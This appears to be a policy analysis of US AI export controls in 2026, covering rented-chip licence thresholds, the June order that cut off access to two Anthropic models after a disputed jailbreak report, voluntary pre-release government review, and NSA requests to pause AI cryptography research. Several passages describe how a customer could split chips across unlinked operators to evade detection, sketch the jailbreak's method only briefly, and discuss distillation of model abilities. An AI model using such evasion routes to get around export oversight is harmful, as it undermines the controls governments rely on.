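An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips between two buildings if the sites are "linked", because BIS counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

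The control also applies to chips that have already been sold. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that owns 2,000 H200s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold and doesn't need a licence. If the customer wants 900 the next year, the operator must apply for a licence before providing them, even if it bought the chips long ago for other customers. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to further chips.

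The rule is less clear about earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable" statements about their legal status. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore have to defend arrangements they had good reason to think were lawful.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. In practice, an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is doing, because the customer could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, which would trigger the licence requirement.

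BIS also added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, the first of which were due on 1 December 2026. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for country groups that include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

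This system is narrower than the one BIS abolished, since most countries no longer face a quota. But it still gives American companies better terms than local ones, and five governments friendly to the United States now have the second-tier status that BIS called a diplomatic mistake in 2025.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. But by 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts to grant licences.

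### What a research agent can do below the threshold

BIS wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models on rented chips. A threshold of 12 million units works much better against training. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers often use for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. With 760 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the old weights control began, would take:

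760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years

Lower-precision arithmetic could halve the time, but a leading developer still couldn't wait that long. A Chinese company that wants to train such a model on rented American chips will need a licence.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of 20 H200 chips. Three standard servers hold 24 chips, which leaves some memory for the work itself. A customer with 760 chips could therefore run about 31 copies. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so if each served 20 agents, the customer would have more than 600 research agents running day and night without a licence. That could be a substantial addition to a laboratory, though it isn't enough for a large commercial service.

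Agents are also easier to spread across sites than a training run. The chips in a training run must exchange data constantly over very fast connections, whereas agents working on separate problems hardly need to communicate. A company could rent 700 chips from each of several independent operators, each of which would see only its own share. BIS might regard the sites as linked if the customer balanced work between them, but it would first have to discover that the customer was doing so.

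AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and running their models overseas. Open weights make this easier because a Brazilian or Malaysian company can download a Chinese model and run it for its own customers. If those customers are not Chinese, the computing power does not seem to go to anyone the control covers. The Chinese developer can gain users this way, though it may earn little from them.

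The rule probably doesn't affect Chinese customers who buy ordinary access to an American company's research agent, because BIS presents it as a measure against renting chips to get around the limits on shipping them. The rule does cover "direct or indirect" access to computing power, so someone could argue that a very large customer of an AI model is indirectly using the provider's chips. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the older position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

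The US control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR would now normally be classified as EAR99, a category that rarely requires a licence. An American developer could apparently sell the weights of its best closed model to a Chinese company without a licence, provided the buyer was not on a restricted list and did not intend a prohibited use. Commercial self-interest makes such a sale unlikely, and BIS could still stop it with an is-informed letter.

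## The June 2026 order that controlled access to two models

Five months before BIS took weights off the control list, the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter about closed models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, and no court has ruled on whether it was lawful.

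### From release to restored access

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as essentially Mythos with added guardrails. Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. A person close to the company told Reuters that government officials had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by Dawn, 2026).

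Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer.

Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses, because export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or a company incorporated elsewhere. A Canadian on a work visa in Ohio therefore needed a licence just as a customer in Toronto did. A single business account might also serve hundreds of employees of many nationalities. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so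 it withdrew both models from all its customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic had few safe alternatives that evening because it faced criminal penalties.

The following Monday, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director in Washington. Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks after it was issued, in a letter dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

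Fable 5, the version Anthropic had made safer for the public, remained unavailable under the original restrictions. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because officials knew who would be using it.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them before being asked, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

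### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. A researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to Reddie. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only when the company refused. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)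 that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic distinguished this narrow method from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the company conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually.

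Anthropic and Sacks disagreed partly because Anthropic described what the demonstration had found, while Sacks described what the jailbreak could make possible. Repairing code and breaking into it both begin with finding a flaw, so a test with harmless results could still expose a serious weakness if the same request also worked on important software with undiscovered flaws. Officials have not published an example of the request working on such software.

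The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the testers had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 security executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But officials may have run unreleased tests that the outside experts couldn't assess.

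The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the administration first tried to get the company to pause the release. The person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters said the administration approached the company on the same Friday it issued the order. If that is right, Anthropic had at most a day to examine a disputed technical finding, decide whether to withdraw its main product and persuade officials of its view.

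Many people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, which a federal judge struck down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Rozenshtein also reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a purely technical concern. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

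### Two legal grounds for one order

Lutnick relied on two provisions that Congress and BIS had written for different purposes. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR authorizes is-informed letters about military intelligence and covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

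The military-intelligence provision allowed Lutnick to act immediately and in private, but it fits the scope of his order poorly. The order covered every foreign person in the world, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Commerce could defend the worldwide scope as a precaution against users who hide their identity. A Chinese intelligence officer could easily work through a front company in a friendly country, and state-sponsored hackers had already used one of Anthropic's commercial agents for espionage. Mayer Brown accept that, given the models' reported offensive abilities, the finding of risk had a factual basis in the public record. However, they found no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person regardless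 of country or use. If the chance of a hidden identity were enough, BIS could require a worldwide licence for almost any useful online service, and the regulation's list of countries would no longer limit anything.

The emerging-technology power has no such list of countries, so it is a better basis for a worldwide control. But it concerns technologies, and Lutnick applied it to two products of one company and not to other models with similar abilities. Members of Congress also noted that the same section of ECRA requires the department to consult other agencies and notify the public before it identifies an emerging technology. Lutnick in effect relied on this power for the order's breadth and on the other provision for its speed, and a court could reasonably have asked whether either provision supported both.

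Commerce also had to treat the models as something export law covers. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before AI models of this kind existed.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might invoke the exclusion for published software and technology, because Fable was widely available. This defence is weaker than it looks, because anyone could buy access to Fable but nobody outside Anthropic could download or copy it. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument. To show that it had published Fable, the company would have to say that giving people access to a model amounts to distributing it, which is close to what Commerce needed to prove.

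### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to an American model, the prompt goes to a data centre and a reply comes back. The model's weights, architecture and source code do not move. Lutnick's letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. The legal dispute is about whether exchanging text with a model counts as either.

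Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have wanted to control. The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce could instead try to control particular dangerous answers, which raises a separate argument about whether an answer can be controlled technology. Lutnick chose the broadest option, which was to control all use of the model.

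Commerce has not defended this choice in court, so the best argument for it comes from outside lawyers anticipating what the department would say. They point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on an American model's answers, so that some of the American model's ability leaves the country even though its weights do not. If export law exists to stop foreign rivals from acquiring an American technology, their method should not matter. Anthropic would find it awkward to deny the danger, since it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way.

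The argument is strongest against customers who send huge numbers of carefully chosen questions. It gives no reason to think that someone who asks Fable to check a contract and keeps one answer has received the model. An order limited to bulk querying, or to known AI developers in China, would have matched the danger much more closely. Anthropic would still have needed time to identify those customers, but it could have kept serving everyone else.

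However, BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 left remote use of software outside export controls. Companies had relied widely on these opinions, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the BIS website after Lutnick sent his letter. BIS could argue that AI models are different, because the opinions concerned ordinary cloud services and none considered a product that customers could partly reproduce from its answers. Commerce did not respond when Reuters asked about its legal authority.

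Another difficulty is that BIS said in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that "potential access" does not do this. For example, a foreign technician who has the password to a folder of chip designs but never opens it has learned nothing about the designs. By the same reasoning, a customer who could distil a model but has not done so has only potential access to whatever distillation might reveal. Commerce's position would be stronger if it could show that a particular customer had copied the model's abilities, but an order based on that evidence would come after the loss.

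The rules on software offer the closest comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code, but BIS expressly excludes object code from it. A skilled engineer can sometimes slowly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, much as a rival can use a model's answers to approximate the model, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one either.

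That comparison helps the Canadian in Ohio more than the customer in Toronto, because the exclusion concerns releases inside the United States. A company that sends controlled object code abroad is still exporting it, but it is sending a copy of the program across the border, which doesn't happen when a model answers a prompt.

Under the law as of June 2026, the case against treating access as an export was stronger than the case for it, but Commerce's practical concern was sound. Reddie observes that people in other countries can now access a capability without possessing the technology, while export law is based on the assumption that access and possession cross borders together.

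Other laws would not have solved the problem easily. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions law, and has done so for Russia. But the government cannot use IEEPA to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The Remote Access Security Act

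Congress has been considering a bill that would settle much of this dispute, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683). Its House sponsors introduced it in April 2025, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they could not buy. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the bill's text and the House debate.

The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item that is under US export jurisdiction and in a different physical location from the user. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers users from any foreign country, whether they are inside or outside the United States. A Canadian in Ohio who uses a model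 on a server in Virginia would apparently be covered.

If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer need the distillation argument to regulate access to a model. The bill would amend the paragraph that allows Commerce to inform individual companies that they need a licence, so the department could also control access by private letter. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. A letter to one company is not a regulation, so Lutnick could perhaps have sent the same order under the new law without telling either committee in advance. The bill would also leave open how Commerce must identify an emerging technology and whether a risk of Chinese espionage justifies a licence requirement for Canadians.

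Critics of the June order can use statements by the bill's supporters as evidence. Representative Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current laws did not explicitly cover such access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed more authority. This inference is fair, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and legislators sometimes write a new law to remove doubt about an old one.

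The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. That committee had already received a companion bill from Senator David McCormick in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still with the committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and there is no sign it has moved since. Both bills will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

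BIS restricted rented chips in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips themselves, so it did not have to rely on the theory that every remote use is an export. The same method would not work well for closed models, because a developer can serve customers all over the world without the weights leaving its own building.

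### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

While Anthropic negotiated, its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion, an American start-up that makes litigation software, had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The case was *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225.

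Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. The ECRA claim was especially important because ECRA exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the ordinary federal law on notice, public comment and judicial review. A challenger therefore has more trouble arguing that an order was merely unreasonable, and has to show that Commerce lacked the power to make it or violated the Constitution.

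The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Neither Commerce nor the next company to receive such an order will have a precedent to rely on. Such orders are also hard to challenge in practice, because a short one can do most of its commercial damage before a judge hears the arguments, and the government can end the case by withdrawing the order.

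Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick five days before Legion sued. In their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, what criteria Lutnick would use to restore access, and who would decide.

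Lutnick explained little of this in his letters to Anthropic on 26 and 30 June. He found that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users of Mythos 5, and then listed the company's commitments, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. Another developer could learn from the episode that cooperation helps, but not how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be.

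Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced similar questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing, which S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

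Kessler's answer about the review is persuasive for the military-intelligence provision, which BIS can use on its own. It leaves open the four members' question about the emerging-technology power, for which they believed the statute required consultation and public notice. A review by other departments might also have improved the order. Defence and intelligence officials could have judged whether the jailbreak helped foreign militaries, and diplomats could have warned how allied governments would react to losing access.

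Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### How the order differed from the 2025 rule

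When Lutnick sent his letter, Commerce was not enforcing the Diffusion rule's control on weights, but the control was still in the regulations, although the Harvard essay and Rozenshtein both treat it as already rescinded. Commerce could therefore have revived a published control on closed weights in June, if the two models exceeded its compute threshold. Reviving it would not have restricted Fable's customers, because the rule did not cover remote access.

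| | Weights control of January 2025 | Directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Two named models, including remote access to them |
| Companies that needed licences | Any company exporting such weights | Anthropic |
| Customers abroad | Free to use the models remotely | Needed a licence in every country |
| Allied companies | Could receive weights under an exception | No general exception |
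| Foreign employees | Exempt if permanent staff of American or allied companies | Covered until 26 June, when Anthropic's staff became exempt for Mythos 5 |
| Notice | Published rule, with about four months to comply | Private letter, with a reported 90 minutes |
| Ways to get relief | Exception, classification ruling or licence | Licence, or negotiation with the Secretary |
| Outcome | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026; Commerce can reimpose it |

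The treatment of foreign employees shows how little time officials had spent on the details. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because of the harm to American business. The Diffusion rule included such an exemption for weights. Lutnick's first letter did not, so it barred some of Anthropic's foreign staff from a model they were working to make safer.

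The difference in notice was just as large. Exporters could comment on the Diffusion rule until the day they had to start complying with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Chips already on their way to a port that day had another 30 days to complete their journey under the old terms, according to JD Supra. Legion and other Anthropic customers had no transition period for software they had built on Fable.

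Neither control offered much of an independent appeal. A company that disagreed with BIS about the 2025 rule could at least calculate whether its model crossed the threshold and ask for a ruling, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to check. BIS's regulations generally let a company appeal an administrative action to the Under Secretary, but here that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. Applying for licences would have been just as impractical for a product with customers in most countries. Anthropic was left to negotiate with Commerce, which could keep the company's best products off the market until it was satisfied.

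There is a good argument for some emergency power of this kind, because a dangerous flaw in a model that anyone can use may need a response within hours, and BIS took months to write the Diffusion rule. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could keep emergency orders fast but make them less arbitrary by having them expire after a week or two unless officials show their evidence to a judge or an independent technical panel. Neither the EAR nor the Remote Access Security Act contains such a limit.

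Without one, the letter also affects companies that never receive it. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next leading laboratory to come forward voluntarily with a new model. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the President's June executive order.

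## Government review before release and requests to withhold research

The process Kessler had in mind comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has that date, though some press reports give 3 June. Under the order, developers may choose to show the government their most capable models before release. By December, officials were also asking companies to withhold cryptography research.

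### How the review works

In May, Trump called off the signing of a stricter version hours before the ceremony, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. The loudest objection was that a review would slow American developers in their race with China, but some also feared that a voluntary process would become mandatory licensing. The signed order allows officials 30 days with each model. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

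The order concerns "covered frontier models", which are defined by their skill at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, sets the threshold using classified tests, after consulting other officials. These tests measure a danger more directly than the Diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations did, but a developer could count its own operations, whereas now it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Because only hacking counts, a model that could run a biology laboratory or improve AI training methods would not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. However, models that are good at AI research are probably good at hacking too, since both depend on writing code.

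A participating developer first asks whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The public may have to wait longer for a model than the month the government gets to review it, which PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described as coming before public release. If a developer gave officials access on 1 March, its partners could receive the model on 31 March, and if they then tested it for three weeks, the public would get it on 21 April. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also has no procedure for what happens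 if officials find something dangerous. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't hold the government to the 30 days.

Trump directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design the review. Lawfare noted that this moved the work to the security establishment from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian standards office that had tested leading models until then. The companies still tell the center about their most sensitive results. The NSA has a strong claim to the main role, because few other agencies employ people who can attack a leading model as a skilled enemy would.

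Anyone in government who can use an unreleased model could misuse it or leak what it can do. The order addresses this in a single phrase, which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It does not set a clearance level or limit how many people may have access. It also does not specify whether officials use the model remotely or receive a copy of the weights. A copy would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

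The framework may answer these questions, but the government has declined to publish it. Officials described it to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies at a meeting on 4 August, and some attendees felt they had received little guidance, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, while publishing the deadlines, the rules for staff and the way to contest a decision would not help anyone cheat. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a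 public-records request for the document. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The framework leaves out open-weight models for now, but officials told the companies in August that they might add them later. The order makes no distinction between open and closed models, so the exclusion does not come from it. Tech Brew suggested that open models were left out because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, which makes a safety review largely ineffective, and because the White House wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason is less convincing, because nobody can recall published weights and a review before release is therefore the only one that could make a difference to an open model.

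### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic had shut off its models. Beforehand, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities, and they asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI agreed and told the government which organisations were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later than OpenAI had planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) describes these events.

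Accounts differ on how much officials controlled the list of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

Officials made their request before the framework existed, since the order gave them until 1 August to write it. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 had met the NSA's threshold, or what officials learned during the 12-day delay that satisfied them. The delay came between the release to partners and the release to the public, a period the order does not limit. That period mattered more to OpenAI's customers than the 30 days people in Washington had argued about in May.

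### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner argues in his Center for American Progress article that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now sets the standards for the strongest models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. Conner argues that companies go along with this because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes the result as licensing in practice. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within a few weeks of the order, the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

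Conner objects to officials having the power to stop a model in secret and without limits, but not to the government stopping a dangerous one. For example, he suggests that officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. This is hypothetical, but nothing in the order would prevent it. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some industry executives who had backed the president's promises of deregulation now consider his improvised controls worse than anything President Biden proposed.

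The reply is based on Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that ignores the review commits no offence. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have gone further without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Another contributor to Just Security thought the order was too weak, arguing that the classified tests are a solid foundation for mandatory review and that the administration undermined them by making participation optional.

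Both sides can be right about the facts they rely on, because the reply concerns the law and Conner's argument concerns how companies and officials behave. The government's response to a leading developer that released a covered model without review, or against an official's wishes, would decide between them. The review would be voluntary in practice if the government did nothing, but not if Commerce responded with an is-informed letter.

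The June order against Anthropic is the closest thing to such a test. If the order followed a refusal, as Sacks says, it supports Conner's view. But Anthropic disputes Sacks's account, and Fable 5 was already on sale, so the case does not show what would happen to a company that skipped the review. It does suggest that taking part in the review offers little protection, since officials had reportedly approved the model before its launch.

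*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them. This was cooperation if the developers changed their own plans after seeing worrying test results, but licensing if officials told them not to release and they felt unable to refuse. The NSA's files may hold stronger evidence of which happened. The text of the framework would also help, especially any passage on what follows when a company declines.

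On present evidence, Conner's description fits the few American companies with the strongest closed models. The government has used export law against one of them, and Kessler has publicly linked that power to the review. The description doesn't fit the rest of the industry, including developers of open-weight models. Unlike ordinary licence applicants, the companies it does fit have no published requirement or known policy for judging applications. Transformer called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

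Companies have since made further voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how a company manages its risks and do not require approval of any particular model. Officials already hold companies to the Accord. In December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the companies to act responsibly and reminded them that they had committed to do so in the Accord (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

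### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also try to control what companies discover with their models. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-run research on cryptography and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reported that Google had paused its work too. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, was unsure whether every company had complied.

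In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that researchers at each company, working independently on unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a software update to one product won't remove them. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematical problems, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

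Much of the older cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. RSA, a widely used method, relies on this difference, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is hard to reverse. The companies have not said which methods they found weaknesses in. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

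A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for the hard calculation, and it can be important without being usable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a model finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The attack has become about 270 million times faster. On a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, it would still take:

2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years

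A second shortcut of the same size would bring the attack down to 2⁷² steps:

2⁷² ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 4,700 seconds, or about 80 minutes

Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how close the real findings are to either case. But the example shows how officials could see no immediate threat and still worry a great deal about the next result. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken this encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

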